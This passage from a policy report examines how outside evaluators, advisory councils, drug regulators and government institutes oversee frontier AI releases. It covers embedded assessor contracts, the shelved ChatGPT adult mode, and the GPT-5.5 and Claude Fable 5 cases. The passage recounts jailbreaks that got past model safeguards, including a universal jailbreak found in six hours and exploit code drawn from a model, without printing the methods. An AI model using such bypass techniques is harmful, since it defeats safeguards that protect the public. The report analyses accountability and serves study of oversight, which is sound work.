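| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

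None of the published terms gives an assessor a veto. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

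Contact with employees is especially restricted. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if Apollo is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

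Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also means that if an employee told an assessor that the chief executive had ignored a warning, Apollo could not publish the account on the employee's word alone. If OpenAI declined to confirm the account, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

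### What METR could publish about Anthropic

The first major result of METR's access at Anthropic appeared on 5 November. It concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. This could matter for safety because faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct problems.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than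 two".

The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but it was misleading about how close that guess came to the company's early warning threshold. Nobody outside could have known this without access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

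METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

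An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was done under older terms that gave Anthropic much broader powers. The company could veto the whole publication or remove anything it liked, but it removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change during the company's review. However, that assessment rested entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so METR had seen much less that a competitor would want. METR's deeper access in the later review made its judgement better informed but harder for outsiders to check. A company's formal right to redact therefore does not reliably predict how much the public will learn.

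### Credibility without control

Critics of outside testing worry that companies gain credibility from it without giving up any control. The company chooses who tests the model, what they test and when, and then launches a model that respected outsiders have examined. Evaluators also recognize this risk. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

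The three days with Astra support the criticism, as does the retreat from "employee-like access". OpenAI received favourable attention for that promise in September and then delivered less. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called it "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees that autumn, so he may have been inclined to judge the company harshly. But Transluce's description of its own terms supports his point about access.

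Evaluators can answer that their findings create a public record that a company has to reckon with later. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, makes a version of this case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views instead of trusting the evaluators' judgement. Competitors could then learn from each other's safety practices. Publication would also expose incompetent evaluators and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

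METR's reviews of Anthropic offer some support for this reply. In May METR complained that the company had ignored the possibility of AI speeding up research before fully automating it. By August Anthropic was publishing a claim about the size of that speed-up, which METR could then compare with the private figures. Anthropic may have planned to publish the claim anyway, but once it had, it could not easily stop reporting or redefine the figure without METR and others noticing. According to NPR, METR's November report also prompted concern about how close companies were to using AI to build more powerful models autonomously, and some people called for regulation.

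A record of this kind limits what a company can plausibly say more than what it can release. It also works slowly. A company embarrassed in November may be more careful with its claims in February, but the model in question is already in use. The record is most effective when it contains a specific claim that someone can check again, such as a factor of two. An assessment that found no evidence of substantially higher risk than from earlier models gives later readers little to hold anyone to.

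The November redactions are more awkward for Cotra's argument. She wrote in September that third-party investigations could not be perfectly transparent, because companies need to protect their intellectual property. But if most of the decisive evidence is redacted, outside scientists have to trust METR's judgement, which is what she wanted to avoid. METR's list of what was missing helps them decide how much to trust METR, but they cannot use it to check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

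### The fifth group with a desk in the building

Suppose the fifth group in the hospital case had tested the model under OpenAI's published contract terms. The group could not have stopped the release, and the published excerpts do not require the company to reply to a written request to wait a month. The company could have summarised the group's work in the system card, but the group would have needed written approval to publish results from an unreleased version. After the launch, the group might have been free to repeat the attack on the public model and publish the results, though a responsible tester would hesitate to disclose the weakness before the company had fixed it.

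An embedded assessor could not have stopped the release either, but it might have reached someone who could. Transluce may take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its unredacted report. The committee can halt a release, so if a warning arrived in time, its members would have to act on it or be able to explain later why they had not. The chief executive would no longer be the only person with the knowledge and power to prevent the attack. By Thompson's criteria, the committee would then share responsibility for a failure to act, but this would not reduce the chief executive's responsibility.

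This works only if the report arrives before the launch, but Transluce's terms do not tie its report to any release or require OpenAI to respond to its conclusions. An embedded assessor can pressure the company to explain its secrecy by publicising a refusal to grant access or a damaging redaction, but the company can still decline to explain why it released a model.

The assessor may also have more to lose than a visiting tester. A group that spends two days on one model loses little if the company never calls again. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, on terms not yet settled, so a harsh report in January could hurt its chances even though OpenAI pays it nothing. The hospital bears the harm whether the evaluator is an assessor or a visiting tester. It might read in the assessor's public report that the company had removed something important, but it couldn't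 tell that the missing passage concerned the weakness that criminals later used.

Either contract could require the company to answer a tester's objection in writing before the launch, in which case the chief executive would have had to open the letter. It could also require the system card to report both the objection and the answer, without the technical details of the attack.

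## Advisory boards

Advisory board members seldom test a company's models, but they discuss its plans and so can question whether it should offer a product at all, which testers rarely get to do. Most board members have full-time jobs elsewhere and know only what the company tells them.

OpenAI set up a board of this kind, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, in October 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* listed eight members, from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company chose the members, many of whom it had already consulted informally. They would attend regular check-ins and meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. OpenAI said it would share what came out of the work, but it did not promise to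 show members unreleased models or test results, publish the council's advice, or reply to objections.

"We remain responsible for the decisions we make," OpenAI wrote. OpenAI thus kept the right to make decisions but gave no one outside the company a right to demand an explanation. As in its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used "we" without identifying a person.

OpenAI cited the launch of parental controls as its example of the members' influence. Individual members had helped it decide which controls to build first and how to word the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. Such advice is useful, and it was easy to accept because OpenAI had already decided to build the controls. The council's first known disagreement with the company was about whether OpenAI should build something at all.

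### The adult mode

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He had not told his staff beforehand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Critics included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Altman replied that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" and, as Fortune (2025) reported, compared the plan to the age limits on R-rated films.

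OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed the council, whose members unanimously objected. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member mentioned users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

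The worry about minors was well founded. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI's age-prediction system at one point misclassified about 12% of underage users as adults. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million people. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

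At least one senior employee, product policy head Ryan Beiermeister, had also raised concerns about the adult mode. She lost her job soon afterward, in early 2026. OpenAI said it dismissed her over an allegation of discrimination, not because of her objections. According to TechRadar, she called the allegation "absolutely false".

On 27 February, while the council's objection was still private, OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). It described working closely with the council on a feature that would let adults choose someone to be notified if they needed support. The update was not false, but it did not mention the adult mode, and readers had no way of knowing that the council had unanimously opposed that plan a month earlier.

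In early March OpenAI postponed the adult mode again. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*, a spokesperson said that the company still wanted to release the feature, but that other work, such as improving the model's intelligence and personality, was a higher priority for more users. The *Journal* then revealed the council's objection. By 26 March OpenAI had put the adult mode on hold indefinitely. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

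### Why OpenAI shelved it

The January objection cannot explain the first delay, which came before it. The objection may have contributed to the delay in early March, but publicity probably did not, unless OpenAI already knew the *Journal* was preparing its story. Only the change from "later" to "indefinitely" came after the public learned what the advisers thought.

There were several other reasons for that change. The *Financial Times* reported that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that this objection may have been decisive. Investors had also seen xAI's chatbot Grok generate sexual images of children, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). When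 engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that one senior employee had left over the plan.

In the same week, OpenAI also closed its video app Sora and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT. The council is not known to have objected to either. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), the legal scholar Gus Hurwitz called ending the adult mode first of all "a pure business decision", like closing Sora, by a company that did not want to alarm potential investors.

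Press accounts disagree about whether the advisers mattered. The Next Web lists them among those who pushed back. The AFP story *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) and a Reuters item by Sriram mention only employees and investors, though both summarise the same *Financial Times* report. Almost everything known about the episode comes from that newspaper and the *Journal*, which relied partly on unnamed sources, so the many other articles add little.

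The best evidence for the council's influence is the reason OpenAI gave. OpenAI said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" and that it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. Emotional dependence was one of the two dangers the council had raised in January. But a company that had dropped the feature for commercial reasons could have given the same explanation, because it is a respectable one.

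OpenAI would probably have shelved the adult mode that spring even without the council, but publication of the advisers' warning made it riskier to overrule them. If Altman had launched the feature in February, few people outside the company would have known about the warning. By late March, news stories about a launch would have quoted it. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that week it told investors that these were among the top risks to its business. The published warning gave investors who were worried about OpenAI's reputation another reason to worry, so their objections and the council's may not have been entirely separate causes of the decision.

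The council had no formal way to create this pressure. Its founding terms did not provide for publishing an objection, and the public found out through a newspaper.

### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, but the council never gave any advice. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. OpenAI later promised no such report.

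More than 2,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, announced he would not serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, saying it could not function as intended.

The employees got their way in nine days because Google depended on them. The council had no such leverage, and Google could end it as easily as it had created it. Its membership was also a difficulty, because a panel chosen for its range of political opinion may represent the public better than eight specialists in health and technology but is less likely to agree unanimously. OpenAI's advisers were hard to dismiss partly because they all agreed on a question within their expertise.

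### How drug committees work

Two councils are too few to show how often decision-makers follow their advisers. American drug regulation has much better data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. Before deciding, it can consult an advisory committee of outside doctors and scientists, along with representatives of patients, consumers and industry. Unlike an AI company, the FDA doesn't earn money from the products it approves.

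The FDA appoints the members of its advisory committees, decides whether to hold a meeting and writes the questions. At the meeting, the manufacturer and the FDA's own reviewers present their evidence, and members of the public may speak. The committee then usually votes, for example on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and members explain their votes aloud. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

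These meetings are public by law, with rare exceptions, so researchers can check what each adviser did. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* used transcripts and membership lists to record individual votes and to distinguish standing members from temporary ones. It had to exclude 15 meetings because they had no public transcript.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) studied 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases, and in three quarters of those it was stricter than its advisers. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng et al., 2023) looked only at prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and found that the FDA departed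 from 12% of votes, usually by being more lenient than the committee.

The difference in direction seems to come mainly from how long the researchers waited. Zhang and colleagues followed decisions for a year. One year after the votes on new drugs in the later study, the FDA had still not approved 22 drugs that committees had supported, and had approved 8 that they had opposed. It was therefore stricter in about three quarters of disagreements, as in the earlier study. By November 2022 it had approved most of those 22 drugs and more of the drugs that committees had opposed, leaving 5 disagreements in which it was stricter and 20 in which it was more lenient.

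| Votes on new drugs, 2010–2021 | Committee in favour | Committee against |
|---|---|---|
| Approved within a year | 85% | 12% |
| Approved by November 2022 | 97% | 33% |
| Median time to approval, if approved | 74 days | 700 days |

A negative vote therefore often preceded a long delay, even for drugs that eventually reached the market. The vote may not have caused the delay, because the FDA's reviewers may have had the same doubts, and manufacturers often needed time to gather new evidence. The decisions on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, are closer to the hospital case. Committees voted to wait for further trial results, but the FDA approved both drugs before those results arrived.

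A high rate of agreement between the FDA and its advisers doesn't prove that the advisers influence its decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may persuade the FDA, may predict what it was going to do anyway, or may be answering questions the FDA has framed to get the answer it wants. The same doubt would apply to an AI company that said it followed its advisory board nine times out of ten.

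The FDA also consults its committees much less than it used to. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and the share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. After a negative vote, the agency rarely asked the committee again before approving the drug. A scoping review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets this as a way to protect the agency's reputation and avoid scrutiny. Daval and colleagues are more cautious and mention the cost of meetings and the pandemic as possible reasons. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that other researchers had questioned whether the FDA has stable and transparent criteria for deciding which drugs to refer.

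### The approval of aducanumab

In November 2020 an FDA committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. One of two large trials had found that it slowed patients' decline, and the other had not. The FDA asked the committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes.

The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds. Aducanumab reduced deposits of a protein called amyloid in the brain, and the agency considered this reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument, although this was where the advisers could have helped most. The approval was therefore not quite a direct rejection of the committee's answer.

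Three committee members resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called the decision probably the worst drug approval in recent American history and later co-wrote the 2023 study of committee votes. His part in the dispute is relevant to that study's criticism of the FDA, though its counts come from public records that anyone can check.

The resignations had force because the public already knew what the committee had advised. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, published an explanation of the decision under her own name, and a named official signs every approval letter. Critics could compare the committee's vote and transcript with the FDA's reasons. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, reviewed the evidence itself and in 2022 limited its coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

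Outsiders learn much less from departures from a private board. By June 2026, OpenAI's page about its council listed six members instead of eight. It no longer included Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski, and it gave no reason. They may have left in protest or because they had no time for the meetings.

### Who answers to whom

Based on the four checks, all three bodies have similar power to stop a decision, but access to their advice differs greatly.

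| | OpenAI's council | Google's council | FDA drug committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the release | OpenAI's leaders | Google's leaders | FDA officials |
| Who must give reasons | Nobody, under the founding terms | Nobody, before it closed | Advisers explain their votes; officials document approvals |
| Who bears the consequences | Users first; OpenAI through lawsuits and lost trust | No advice, so no release to judge | Patients first; then the manufacturer and the FDA's reputation |
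| Who can see the advice | OpenAI and the members, until the press found out | Readers of a planned summary | Anyone |

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can also delay a release on safety grounds. Transluce may take disputes to that committee, but the council's founding terms did not mention such an option.

Advisers bear few consequences for bad advice, though outsiders may blame them, as they may blame testers, for a release they opposed. A public vote protects advisers from this blame and makes it harder for them to claim later that they had doubts all along.

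### Choosing one's own advisers

A company's advisory board can oppose the company's plans even though the company appoints its members. OpenAI picked every member of its council, and every member opposed the plan for the adult mode. The FDA also picks its own advisers, and they voted against 66 of 219 new drugs, or 30%.

Most members of OpenAI's council work for universities, hospitals or nonprofits. Their careers depend more on their standing among colleagues than on another invitation from OpenAI, so they risk little by disagreeing with the company. An evaluator whose whole business is testing frontier models has more to lose if a developer cuts off its access.

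We can't infer from one unanimous objection how often company boards object, because newspapers are much more likely to report a revolt than a meeting at which everyone agreed. The FDA's 30% is more reliable, but the agency may refer mainly difficult cases to its committees, and more disagreement is expected in those. Zhang and colleagues also found that advisers' conflicts of interest were not associated with disagreement between committee and agency. This is only slightly reassuring, because a compromised committee and a compromised agency could agree on the wrong answer.

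Sceptics have a stronger argument that a company can appoint honest experts and still consult them too late, ask them a narrower question than the one it is deciding, or not consult them at all. The FDA did not ask its advisory committee to vote on the amyloid argument, and in 2021 it approved most new drugs without consulting a committee. OpenAI briefed its council on the adult mode three months after Altman had announced it.

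OpenAI could have asked about erotica earlier, because it was already consulting many of the future members informally in 2025, before it set up the council. If they had said no, Altman could have dropped the idea without going back on a public promise.

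## Government testing before release

Governments that test frontier models before release have mostly not claimed the power to refuse approval, unlike the FDA, which can reject a drug whatever its advisers recommend. The two best-known testing bodies, one British and one American, work under voluntary agreements with the companies, and both have stated in writing that their results are not an approval. In June 2026, however, the US government used export controls against a newly launched model that its officials had helped to test, and the company took the model offline for everyone.

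### Two institutes that certify nothing

Britain set up its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It focuses on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and it evaluated 16 models in its first year.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a pilot scheme with three tiers of testing. The lightest is automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checks and a report. If the results are worrying, staff spend a week or two drawing out the model's abilities by hand. A large jump in ability calls for several weeks of expert work and sometimes a trial comparing people who use the model with people who use existing tools such as internet search. If a company hands over a model ten days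 before launch, the institute may have time only for automated tests, and it warns against drawing strong conclusions from those alone.

Good access can partly make up for a lack of testing time. When the institute tested safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it models with some guardrails removed, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack the remaining ones separately.

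UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that the institute is "not a regulator", does not aim to designate any system as "safe", and is "ultimately not responsible for release decisions". In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, added that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and wrote, "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model." They held developers ultimately responsible for safety.

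The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

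NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it models with reduced safeguards so it can measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where specialists from other agencies can take part.

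US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model and warned readers not to treat the results as "an indication of whether any evaluated AI system or subcomponent thereof is safe". They had tested a pre-launch version, and an updated version might have behaved differently.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI should also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a duty the British institute lacks. This gives CAISI some reason not to embarrass an American company, although the security agencies it works with may push it the other way.

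The disclaimers reflect real doubts about a young science and protect the institutes from blame if a model they have tested does harm, but they appear mostly in technical documents. People who mistake private testing for approval will probably make that mistake more readily when a government does the testing, particularly if they learn of the test from a company's launch announcement.

Developers can also withdraw voluntary access. They were reportedly asked in 2026 to withhold models from the British institute, though the request was reversed in October. Under a voluntary agreement, the institute could not have required developers to share them. Ilott and Leung had hoped in 2024 that a planned law would give the institute more power and independence.

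### Six hours with GPT-5.5

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave both institutes a version close to the one it planned to launch and another that refused fewer requests about hacking. According to OpenAI's system card, CAISI's experts found the model slightly better than GPT-5.3-Codex at tasks such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The British institute judged it the strongest model it had tested on short hacking tasks, though the lead was within the margin of error.

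In one of ten attempts, the model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. An attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, if the true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent. However, the simulated network had no active defences, and the model failed a second simulation involving an industrial control system.

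GPT-5.5's safeguards were especially important because OpenAI planned to offer the model to the public. The British testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. It got the model to give forbidden answers to every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it sent to the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model without that check.

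OpenAI had also engaged outside red teams, and the final safeguards blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that those teams had found and verified. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. But blocking known attacks doesn't show that the safeguards would stop new ones, and a skilled attacker will look for those. The testers who had broken the earlier safeguards in six hours never got a proper second attempt. Waiting for one might have delayed the launch by only a few days, given how quickly they had succeeded the first time.

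Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He thought government testing was of limited use when a company has "no obligation to listen". He accepted that OpenAI's new safeguards might be robust and that the company also monitored users and banned suspicious accounts. But he objected to private companies making the final decision, and thought this objection applied equally to Anthropic.

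The test still had effects that a private warning would not have had. OpenAI changed its safeguards because of the jailbreak and published both the jailbreak and the failure to verify the fix. If criminals later got past the safeguards, their victims could show that OpenAI had known the fix was not independently confirmed. The institute could show that it had found the problem and had no power to delay the launch. In this case, consultation made it easier to determine who was responsible for the release.

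### Three days of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on its safeguards. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

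At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, relied heavily on the company's earlier consultation. It said that the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had attacked Fable's safeguards "for thousands of hours in total" before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. This total combines everyone's work, and readers cannot tell from it how many hours the US government contributed or whether any official had advised against the launch.

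Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, but said the directive gave no specific details. Officials had described the method only verbally. According to the company, the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow problem, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

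In the jailbreak, researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other researchers could repeat the comparison if they had Amazon's report.

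Amazon is not obviously hostile to Anthropic. Transformer reported in April that Amazon was investing another $5 billion in the company. The researchers may simply have found something that worried them, as the fifth group did in the hospital case, but this warning reached someone who could act on it.

### The government's account

The US government gave much less explanation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted soon afterwards that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent many such letters about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment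 to China. Just Security called the breadth of this order unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

News reports suggest the jailbreak was more alarming than Anthropic described. According to the risk intelligence firm RANE (2026), Amazon's report concerned access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, and made the White House worry that China could use the model. Anthropic said the researchers had used Fable for routine defensive work. Outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate without reading the letter or Amazon's report.

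When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

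Some observers suspected a political motive for the directive. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused contract terms that would have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Others thought Anthropic had invited the directive by advertising how dangerous its models were. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release".

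UC Today's *Why the US Restricted Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* found the timing suspicious because the government had taken part in months of closed testing but acted only after the public launch. A simpler explanation is that officials learned of Amazon's jailbreak only after the launch. Reported restrictions on an OpenAI model later in the year would also be evidence against the idea that the government was merely punishing Anthropic. But it is hard to rule out bad motives when a government doesn't give its reasons.

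### How Fable came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

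It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. A jailbreak like the one RANE described would score much higher.

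*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, in the *Washington Examiner*, attributed the end of the controls to the additional safeguards, which may be right. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so one part of the department apparently thought highly of the old safeguards, while another had considered them too weak for foreigners to use the model. Both views could be reasonable, because strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap. But CAISI had in effect certified the safeguards, although it was not supposed to certify anything, and the public learned of its opinion from Anthropic.

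It is also unclear who in the government made the decision. Lutnick announced the end of the controls, and CAISI tested the changes. Over the previous ten weeks Anthropic had also dealt with the Treasury, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science, and several national security agencies, as they developed a new policy on frontier models. Any of them may have supported or opposed the suspension.

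### What the earlier testing was worth

Anthropic faced the suspension despite thousands of hours of testing. The testing did not bind the government, because the government had never approved the model.

Governments have good reason to remain free to act after a test finds no problems, because testers can try only some of the possible attacks and new ones appear after launch. If a clean result guaranteed that officials would not intervene, companies would want quick, easy tests, and cautious officials might refuse to test at all.

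The government's decisions in 2026 were hard to predict from the test results. In April the British institute completely broke GPT-5.5's safeguards and could not confirm the repair, but the model stayed on the market. In June Fable went offline over what its maker called a narrow jailbreak, although nobody had found a universal one. The cases differ in important ways, since the British institute does not control American exports, OpenAI's repair may have worked, and the model underlying Fable may have been more dangerous in the wrong hands. Even so, neither company could have known beforehand which test results would lead the government to act. Anthropic's proposed scale would help only if officials also committed to thresholds on it.

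The testing did help Anthropic in less formal ways. The company could tell customers that experienced outsiders had attacked the safeguards, which mattered because it was preparing to go public. CAISI may also have checked the new safeguards faster because it already knew the old ones. Companies therefore have reasons to cooperate even without a promise in return.

Before June, if a model did harm, officials could argue that they had only given advice. The suspension showed that they can, in practice, remove an American model from the market, so letting one through is now a choice. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, that makes them as responsible for the release as the company is. This applies more to the commerce secretary than to CAISI's testers, who cannot issue export controls. The power is also indirect, because Americans, including American criminals, could have kept using Fable if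 Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

### Executive Order 14409

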